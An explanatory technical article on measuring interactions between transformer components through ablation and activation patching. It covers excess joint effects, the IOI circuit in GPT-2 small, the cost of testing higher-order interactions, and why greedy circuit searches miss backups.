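# Measuring interactions between components of large models: cost, sampling error and non-uniqueness

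## Components, ablation and what counts as an interaction

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. The basic experiment, similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, is to switch off one part or overwrite its output and see how the network's output changes. If the network completes sentences less well without the part, the part presumably helped.

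That inference holds if the parts contribute independently, but often they don't. A part may have a backup, so that removing either one does little and removing both does a lot. Or two parts may form a chain, where breaking the second link has no further effect once the first is broken. In both cases the parts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of the other, and effects measured one at a time do not add up to the joint effect.

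### Heads, layers, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Between the input and the logits, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that the model updates layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

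Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through an attention layer and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by taking a weighted mix of the information at earlier positions and adding the result at the current one. The weights are how strongly the head "attends" to each earlier position. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through a non-linear function, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

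All outputs go into one sum, but their effects generally don't add up, because every later layer takes the sum as its input and responds to it non-linearly. The effects would add up if the sum went straight to the logits. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines the effect of adding a fixed vector to the stream at one layer. The final state does not just shift by that vector, because all the later layers now compute something different, mostly owing to the MLPs' non-linear functions and the normalisation steps that rescale the stream. Two heads with no direct connection can therefore still interact through any later layer that takes in both of their outputs.

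### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means running the model with the component's output, its activation, replaced by a value that should carry no information about the input. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. This is easy but somewhat arbitrary, because later layers may rely on the component's average activation as a constant offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason. The paper used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation on another input, drawn at random. One argument for it, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats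 from earlier work, is that zeros and means both take the network too far from activations it could really have.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input more deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component with its saved value, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Components that register only that the sentence is English, or that a place name comes next, should behave alike on both prompts, so patching them changes little. The experiment therefore isolates the components that handle the landmark. Researchers use the terms loosely, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat "resample ablation" as another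 name for patching, but it is useful to distinguish an input drawn at random from one chosen for its contrast.

All these experiments need a number to summarise the output. A common one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives because it is close to linear in the final residual stream. A component can easily raise it by a fixed amount, but the same component's effect on an answer's probability depends on what that probability already was.

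### The excess joint effect

Suppose a researcher has settled on a model, a set of prompts, a kind of ablation, an output score and a list N of candidate components. The value function v(S) is the score when the components in the set S stay intact and the researcher ablates all the other candidates. So v(N) is the score of the untouched model, and v(∅) is what remains when every candidate is gone. The loss from ablating a set A is the drop from the untouched score:

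loss(A) = v(N) − v(N without A)

For two components i and j, the excess joint effect is the loss from ablating both, minus the two separate losses:

excess(i, j) = loss(i and j) − loss(i) − loss(j)

Computing the interaction between i and j takes four values of v: with nothing ablated, only i ablated, only j ablated, and both ablated. Three networks, each with two components and an output between 0 and 1, show how the interaction behaves. In the OR network either component alone is enough for an output of 1, in the AND network both are necessary, and in the third each component contributes one half. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a model into these types and calls the third an ADDER.

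| Network | Loss without 1 | Loss without 2 | Loss without both | Excess joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive excess indicates that components back each other up, and a negative excess indicates that they work in series. Single ablations are more misleading in the OR network, where both effects are zero and neither component appears to matter. Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem because it tests causes by asking "would the effect have happened without this?" When two causes are each sufficient, the answer is yes for both. In the AND network, single ablations detect both components but count the same unit of output twice.

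Papers differ on the sign of the interaction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the pair interaction as above. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses the same definition in its measurements for a head and an MLP layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reverses the sign in its theoretical section. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the opposite sign to the definition above, so positive means synergy, as in the AND network, and negative means redundancy.

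The sign of the interaction reverses if we start from the fully ablated network and restore components. In the OR network, restoring either component gains 1 and restoring both also gains only 1, so the joint gain is 1 less than the sum of the separate gains. Restoring and ablating use the same four values of v and always give results of equal size and opposite sign. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice about patching follows from the same asymmetry. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run reveals both components of an OR, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run reveals both components of an AND.

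### Three or more components

With three components there are three pairs, and there may also be something left over that no pair accounts for. The principle of inclusion and exclusion isolates it. Take the joint loss, subtract the losses of the pairs, and add back the single losses:

excess(1, 2, 3) = loss(1, 2, 3) − loss(1, 2) − loss(1, 3) − loss(2, 3) + loss(1) + loss(2) + loss(3)

For larger sets, the signs keep alternating with the size of the subset. Gong and colleagues call the size of the set the order of the interaction, so a single loss has order one and the excess of a pair has order two. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the matching identity for activation patching. The effect of patching a whole set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components.

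More intuitively, the three-way term is the amount by which the excess of components 1 and 2 changes when component 3 is also ablated. In an OR network with three components, any one of which suffices, ablating one or two components gives a loss of 0 because at least one survives. Every pair therefore has an excess of 0, but the triple has an excess of 1, so testing every pair would not reveal the interaction.

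In the three-component AND network, every loss is 1, so each pair has an excess of −1 and the triple comes to 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, the same as in the OR network. The rule that a positive sign means backup therefore holds only for pairs. From order three on, the sign has to be interpreted together with the lower-order terms.

### What the number depends on

An excess joint effect depends on measurement choices as well as on the model, and these choices can determine whether any interaction appears. The first choice is the ablation value. Suppose the OR network outputs 1 whenever the activations of its two components sum to at least 1, and both activations are 1 on this prompt. Zero ablation gives an excess of +1. If each component is active on half of the reference inputs, however, its mean activation is 0.5. Mean ablation of both components then gives a sum of exactly 1, so the output stays at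 1 and the excess is 0.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can harm a model. The replacement deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it may also "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is false or contradicts what other components carry. To reduce spoofing, they look for the replacement constant that harms the model least. For the median component of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the loss on a standard task under this optimal constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By their argument, the excess loss under the other three methods is all due to spoofing. Spoofing can also affect joint measurements, where two replacements may contradict each other as well as the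 rest of the model.

The same sensitivity affects tests of whole circuits, the subsets of components that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that circuit scores shift with seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Repeating experiments with a second ablation method is a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation.

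Measured interactions depend on the prompts. In activation patching, the contrasting prompt determines what the replacement removes. If the two prompts barely differ, patching changes the components' activations very little, and interactions tend to be small. Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. If a pair behaves like an OR on half of the prompts and like an AND on the other half, its mean excess is zero.

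The last choice is the scale of the output. Imagine two components that each add 2 to the logit difference between two names, and suppose for simplicity that no other token is possible. The same three states of the model then look like this on three scales:

| Output score | Intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Excess joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 | −40.8 |
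| Probability of the right name | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The components are independent on the first scale, seem to work in series on the second, and look like backups on the third. The logit difference is the logarithm of the probability ratio, so taking a logarithm removes an interaction here, but it can also create one. Scores of 7 with both components intact, 4 with either one ablated and 1 with both ablated are additive, but their base-2 logarithms (2.81, 2 and 0) have an excess of +1.19. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 2 extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

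In the pure OR and AND networks, the output takes only two values, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the sign of the excess unchanged. Such a rescaling can change the sign in intermediate cases, which are the usual ones in trained models.

### The IOI task

Much of the evidence on interactions comes from one small test case, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model reads an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. On 100,000 such sentences, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. For their mean ablations, they averaged activations over sentences with the same grammar but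 three unrelated names, which removes the information that one name occurs twice.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced GPT-2 small's ability to identify the indirect object of a sentence to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Most of these heads fit a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first and record where the repeated name stood.
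- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this signal on to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
- Name mover heads, three in number, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.
- Backup name mover heads, of which there are eight, mostly start to do the name movers' job when those are missing.

Wang and colleagues found the last group, the backup name movers, unexpectedly. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses. The circuit thus seems to contain both toy networks, with a chain from the duplicate-token heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and a set of alternatives at the end of that chain. Gong and colleagues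 found that ablating the name movers and backups together lowers the logit difference by 1.30 units, while the drops from ablating the eleven heads one at a time add up to 0.67.

That result depended on knowing which eleven heads to ablate together. Wang and colleagues had identified them by hand, for one behaviour in a model that was small even at the time. Larger models have many more heads, and far more neurons than heads, and for most of their behaviours there is no list of candidate components to start from. Can researchers recover the interactions among these components from a feasible number of measurements?

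## What single-component patching scores leave out

Before recovering the interactions in a large model, researchers can check whether those interactions matter for their study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a check that patches one component at a time and measures how much each component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the check shows that the usual score ranks some of the most important heads far down the list.

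### Splitting the score

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation. Most circuit studies use noising.

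In both cases, the prompt also affects the output by routes that avoid the patched component. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers past it, and the other heads in its layer add outputs of their own. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. A component M and its bypass B can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four forward passes. In the notation of the value function, with M and B as the two candidates and corrupted activations as the replacements, the outputs are:

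| Prompt | Activation of M | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | v(M, B) |
| Clean | Corrupted | v(B) |
| Corrupted | Clean | v(M) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | v(∅) |

Noising compares the two runs on the clean prompt, and denoising compares the two runs on the corrupted prompt:

NIE = v(M, B) − v(B)

PIE = v(M) − v(∅)

The names stand for natural indirect effect and pure indirect effect. They come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The difference between the two scores is the interaction term:

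INT = NIE − PIE = v(M, B) − v(B) − v(M) + v(∅)

A noising score is therefore PIE + INT. PIE is the component's contribution when everything around it is corrupted, and INT is how much that contribution changes when everything around it is clean.

Epidemiologists call the same quantity mediated interaction. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates it with acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In the paper's simplified version, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so the inflammation causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect through the inflammation is therefore all INT. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so that effect is all PIE.

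The excess joint effect of M and B is v(M) + v(B) − v(M, B) − v(∅), and INT has the opposite sign. INT is negative for a component that the rest of the model can replace and positive for one that works only together with the rest. In the OR network, with the second component as the bypass of the first, PIE is 1, NIE is 0 and INT is −1. In the AND network, PIE is 0, NIE is 1 and INT is +1.

### Necessary and sufficient components

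Heimersheim and Nanda had already explained the gap between noising and denoising in terms of AND and OR gates. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. In their example, components A and B feed into C, and only C connects directly to the output. Both methods find C, but denoising misses A and B if C is an AND gate, and noising misses them if C is an OR gate.

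Denoising C works in both cases because its clean activation already contains the results of A and B. A late component can therefore restore the behaviour by itself even when it depends on many earlier ones. Real backups compensate less fully than those in an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which would leave 30% for noising to detect.

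Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to sort a circuit's connections. They search for the circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that only noising finds count as AND, those that only denoising finds count as OR, and those that both find count as ADDER. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different, necessary functions. The two searches must be equally strict; otherwise, some ADDER connections end up in the AND or OR group. The sorting also discards the size of the interaction, which INT retains.

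### Why the choice of prompts matters

If INT differs from head to head, noising and denoising can rank the heads differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation between NIE and PIE was about 0.99. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names (pABC).

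The four passes show why similar prompts give similar rankings. If changing the prompt doesn't change M, patching M has no effect in either direction. If it doesn't change the bypass, noising and denoising move the model between the same two states, so NIE equals PIE. INT is therefore nonzero only if both change and the later layers respond non-linearly to their sum. When the changes are small, the response is close to linear, so INT, which is an average of the response's curvature, is small too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads away from their clean values, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

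Prompts with similar wording can still produce different activations. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The corrupted prompt only replaces 32 with 01, yet the correlation was 0.517, about as low as for IOI with three new names.

An early result that seemed to justify ignoring interactions also used very similar prompts. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 models by changing "she" to "he". Overwriting the attention weights of all heads at once had nearly the same effect as the sum of the heads' separate effects, with differences of 0.7% to 11.3%. The paper also tested neurons, using a change from a profession, such as "nurse", to "man" or "woman". In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects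 summed to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3.

The output scale may explain much of that gap. Vig and colleagues measured the ratio of two probabilities, and contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. A shift of 4.7 in the logit difference multiplies the ratio by about 110. If many neurons each contribute a small part of that shift, without interacting in the logits, their separate effects on the ratio still sum to only about 4.7. The pronoun swap changed the ratio by about 25% in GPT-2 small, which is too little for the scale to make much difference.

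Choosing similar prompts to keep INT small can hide components, because patching only detects those that respond to the change. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name. With such prompts, none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repetition, ranks in the top 26 under noising. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second.

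### Benchmarks with little interaction

Researchers often test circuit-discovery methods on networks whose circuits they know in advance, such as those the tool Tracr makes by compiling short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT is very small in these compiled networks. The networks are piecewise linear, so a component and its bypass do not interact as long as all four passes fall within one linear piece. A discovery method can therefore do well on them without being able to handle interactions.

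Compiled networks are also unrealistic in that most of their weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to imitate 85 Tracr programs, and one more to implement a simplified IOI circuit. These networks may contain more interaction than compiled ones because they are trained. But the training penalises a network whenever patching a component of the intended circuit doesn't change the output as the matching change to the program would, which should discourage backups. The simplified IOI circuit is a chain of a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

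### Heads that each score misses

For the original IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE and PIE on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. They patched in activations from the corrupted prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues had used average activations. No prompt produces the average activations, so with that method there is no corrupted run in which to measure PIE. The table shows some of the heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

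| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
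| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

Restoring L9H9 alone in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it alone in the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the head's contribution shrinks by 2.281 when the rest of the model is clean. Noising L9H6 raises the logit difference, which makes the head look harmful. Aghilar and colleagues, who evaluated all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, also found that L9H6 worsens the prediction in its least favourable context, but contributes in others. Noising also ranks too low the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues found to behave most like name movers. These heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, which measures the effect of restoring a head, but between 15th and 128th by NIE, which measures the effect of noising it.

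Denoising misses most of the heads at the start of the chain. The circuit has nine heads that detect the repeated name, either directly (the duplicate-token heads) or through the token after its first occurrence (the previous-token and induction heads). All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even when patching restores the signal about which name to avoid, the name movers have neither name to copy.

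### Patching several components together

The loss from patching a whole set is the sum of the single effects plus the interactions within the set. Each single effect is itself PIE + INT, so there are three sums:

loss(set) = sum of PIE + sum of INT + sum of xINT

The last term, xINT, is the cross-interaction. Unlike INT, it has the same sign as the excess joint effect, and for a given subset the two are equal. A negative xINT between two components means that each contributes less once the other is gone.

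Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to the IOI circuit as a whole, treating its 26 heads as one unit and the other 118 heads as another. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The cross-interaction makes up the difference, apart from rounding:

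4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

The heads outside the circuit thus add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Ablating all the heads reduced the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts cannot explain the result. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the connections in the IOI and Greater-Than circuits.

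Cross-interactions between individual heads confirm the chain that Wang and colleagues described. xINT is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine repetition-detecting heads. It is largest in magnitude between L8H6 and L5H5, at −0.503.

The same analysis corrects an earlier account of the Greater-Than circuit, which described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain. In a chain, xINT should be negative wherever one layer relies on another, but it is +0.134 between MLP 2 and MLP 3, and +0.216 between MLP 1 and MLP 2, which the account did not link. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The layers partly compensate for each other, so single ablations understate their importance.

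### INT as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT instead of trying to remove it, as Ikram and VanderWeele do for medical research. Ranking heads by PIE would remove INT but miss the heads that detect the repeated name. Measuring INT also takes little compute. All heads share the clean and corrupted runs and each head needs two more, so measuring every head in GPT-2 small takes 290 forward passes per prompt pair. A large INT is a sign that a head's score depends on the prompts and on the state of other components, and that a circuit built from the highest-scoring heads may leave out important parts.

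The sign of INT hints at a head's role but does not identify the components it interacts with. The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which wrongly suggests that three of them stand in for the name movers. Ablating the name movers changes the effect of those three by at most 0.02. It raises the NIE of the fourth, L10H2, from 0.05 to 0.31, although L10H2's INT is only −0.07.

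Positive values are also ambiguous. The circuit contains two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. Like the heads that detect the repeated name, they have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have the opposite sign. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, each lowers that score half as much. A positive xINT with a harmful component can therefore arise without any backup, because the harm depends on the partner.

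A small INT does not rule out strong interactions either. INT compares only two states of the bypass, entirely clean and entirely corrupted, and the influences of different heads can cancel out in that comparison. The backup head L11H2 has an INT of 0.002, yet ablating the three name movers changes its NIE from −0.36 to +0.24. Wang and colleagues found such relationships by ablating whole groups of heads. Measuring INT head by head would have missed this one.

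## How the number of measurements grows with the number of components

Measuring the interaction between two particular heads takes only four values of v. Measuring the excess joint effect of k particular components takes 2^k values, one for each subset, so even ten components require only 1,024. The number of measurements becomes large when researchers don't know in advance which sets interact. If any set might, they have to test them all, and there are usually far more sets than components.

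### Counting the sets

The number of sets of k components that one can choose from n is "n choose k":

C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Going from subsets of size k to size k + 1 multiplies the count by (n − k)/(k + 1), so GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 47 times as many triples as pairs. There are 2^n subsets in total, because each component is either in a subset or not.

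The table compares GPT-2 small with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight language model from Meta. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons.

| Candidates | n | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 17 million | 2 × 10^43 |
| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 178 million | 46 billion | 2 × 10^308 |
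| MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 105 billion | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^21 | about 10^138,098 |

Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triples by eight, but it squares the number of subsets.

Testing every pair takes fewer than four measurements per pair, because the pairs share the measurements of the intact model and the single ablations. For the heads of GPT-2 small, testing every pair takes 10,296 joint ablations, 144 single ablations and one intact run, a total of 10,441 measurements. Including triples raises the total to 497,785.

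### From sets to computing time

Each measurement is normally an average over many prompts, and each prompt needs its own forward pass. With 1,000 prompts, measuring all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10.4 million passes, while measuring INT on 1,000 prompt pairs takes 290,000. Studies of noisier effects need more prompts.

Token positions can add another factor. The IOI sentence about Mary and John has about 14 tokens, and a researcher may want to know at which of them a head matters. Ablating both heads of a pair at the same position, one position at a time, multiplies the number of joint ablations by 14, to 144,144. But heads often interact across positions, as when a duplicate-token head acts at the second "John" and a name mover acts at the end. To cover those cases, a researcher can treat each head at each position as a separate candidate. This gives 2,016 candidates and about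 2 million pairs, an increase by a factor close to 14 squared.

To convert passes into time, we need a measured speed. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, ablated sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and scored the model on 120 multiple-choice history questions. Each set took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, which is about 14 milliseconds per question. At that speed, and assuming that ablating neurons takes no longer than ablating heads, the joint ablations in Llama-3.1-8B would take:

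| Sets to ablate | Time on one GPU | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 29 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Pairs of heads | 10 days | 15 minutes |
| Triples of heads | 9.6 years | 3.5 days |
| Quadruples of heads | 2,450 years | 2.5 years |
| Single neurons | 9 days | 13 minutes |
| Pairs of neurons | 5,700 years | 5.7 years |

A small research group can therefore measure all pairs of heads, at least for one task and 120 prompts. Measuring all triples requires a large cluster, and almost no one could measure all pairs of neurons. Computation before the earliest ablated component is the same as in the intact run and can be reused, but for a random pair this saves only about a third of the work.

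Butler and colleagues studied only three layers, or 96 heads, at a time and measured 5,000 random subsets in about two and a half hours. That many measurements would have covered all 4,560 pairs of those heads, but only 3% of the triples.

### Why an arbitrary function needs every subset

No method can recover all the interactions from fewer measurements unless it assumes something about v. Suppose a researcher has measured the loss for every set except one, T. By inclusion-exclusion, excess(T) is loss(T) plus or minus the losses of T's smaller subsets. If loss(T) were higher by δ, excess(T) would also be higher by δ, and the excess of every larger set containing T would shift up or down by δ. The existing measurements would be the same either way, so they cannot determine any of these excesses.

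A network might tolerate every ablation except that of one particular combination of 70 heads. Until the researcher tries that combination, the results are the same as for a network in which no head matters, so choosing each ablation based on earlier results doesn't help find it.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, make the same point about Möbius coefficients. These are the counterparts of excess joint effects when one starts from the fully ablated network and restores components. Computing all of them for an arbitrary function requires all 2^n values of v. Kang and colleagues computed the full set for models with about 20 inputs, or about a million subsets. At 1.7 seconds each, a million subsets would take about three weeks, and each additional component would double the time.

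### Why knowing the weights does not settle the matter

The argument above concerns information, so it holds however fast the computer is. But it assumes the network is a black box that could respond to ablations in any way. Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion parameters determine all 2^1,024 values of v for a given set of prompts, and researchers can read those parameters. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to get the answer from them.

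A problem can be easy to solve even when there are a huge number of subsets to choose from. Navigation software, for example, quickly finds the shortest of a huge number of routes on a road map. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, therefore asked which questions about circuits have efficient algorithms, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They studied MLPs, with single neurons as the components. They call a circuit *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed.

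The table gives their results for circuits that only have to work on known inputs. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm exists, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

| Task | Exact answer | Approximate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest set whose ablation changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest set to patch so that the output becomes that of another input | Hard | Hard |
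| Decide whether the output survives every ablation of up to k neurons from a list | Hard in general, feasible for short lists | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Efficient | Not applicable |

The approximation results show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits.

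The proof for the smallest sufficient circuit shows how interactions cause the difficulty, because each neuron's value depends on which others are in the circuit. The proof turns a network of acquaintances into a neural network, with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of people who know each other. A pair's neuron acts as an AND gate, active only if the neurons of both people are intact. The output neuron activates only if a certain number of pair neurons are active. The circuit that achieves this with the fewest neurons comes from a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and finding such a group of the required size is NP-hard.

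Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may involve every input. For known inputs, checking is easy, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search can be translated into a logic problem for existing solvers. These solvers often do well in practice on problems that are hard in theory.

These worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, but not that GPT-2 small is a hard case. They also require the circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, whereas most studies accept a small change in a logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are much easier, because existing search methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Still, because transformers contain MLPs, finding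 the smallest circuit of neurons in an arbitrary language model is hard in general.

### What greedy searches miss

Researchers usually save time by using single-component results to choose which interactions to measure. One way is to ablate each component alone, keep those with the largest effects, and look for interactions only among them. Keeping 20 of GPT-2 small's heads cuts the number of pairs from 10,296 to 190. In the OR network, however, both single losses are zero, so neither component makes the shortlist and the researcher never ablates the pair. Similarly, for IOI, a shortlist of the top 20 heads by noising would include the name mover L9H9 but not L9H6.

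A second search, which restores components one at a time to the fully ablated network, would find the OR pair, but the two searches together can still miss an interaction. For example, a network with four components might output 1 whenever (1 or 2) and (3 or 4) are intact. Ablating any one component changes nothing, because the other component in its pair is still intact. Restoring any one to the fully ablated network also changes nothing, because the other pair is still fully ablated. Both searches would therefore miss all four components.

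Another greedy method starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the network keeps the behaviour. In the OR network, it removes component 1 without loss and then has to keep component 2. The resulting circuit is faithful and as small as possible, but it doesn't show that a backup exists. If the method had tried removing component 2 first, it would have kept component 1 instead.

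Pruning can also keep components that aren't needed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs, x and y, in which the network should output y. One component of the circuit computes y and two others each compute x. The circuit outputs the XOR of all three, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one component breaks it, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though the component that computes y is enough by itself.

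How thorough the pruning is determines its cost. Hadad and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Finding a faithful circuit with at least one component it cannot lose takes about log₂ n tests of faithfulness. One can remove components in a fixed order and use binary search to find a point where the behaviour breaks. That is about 10 tests for Llama's heads and 19 for its MLP neurons, but the circuit may contain many superfluous components.
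- Trying each component once takes n tests.
- Repeating the sweep until no single component can go takes on the order of n² tests in the worst case, and can still end with the cancelling pair.

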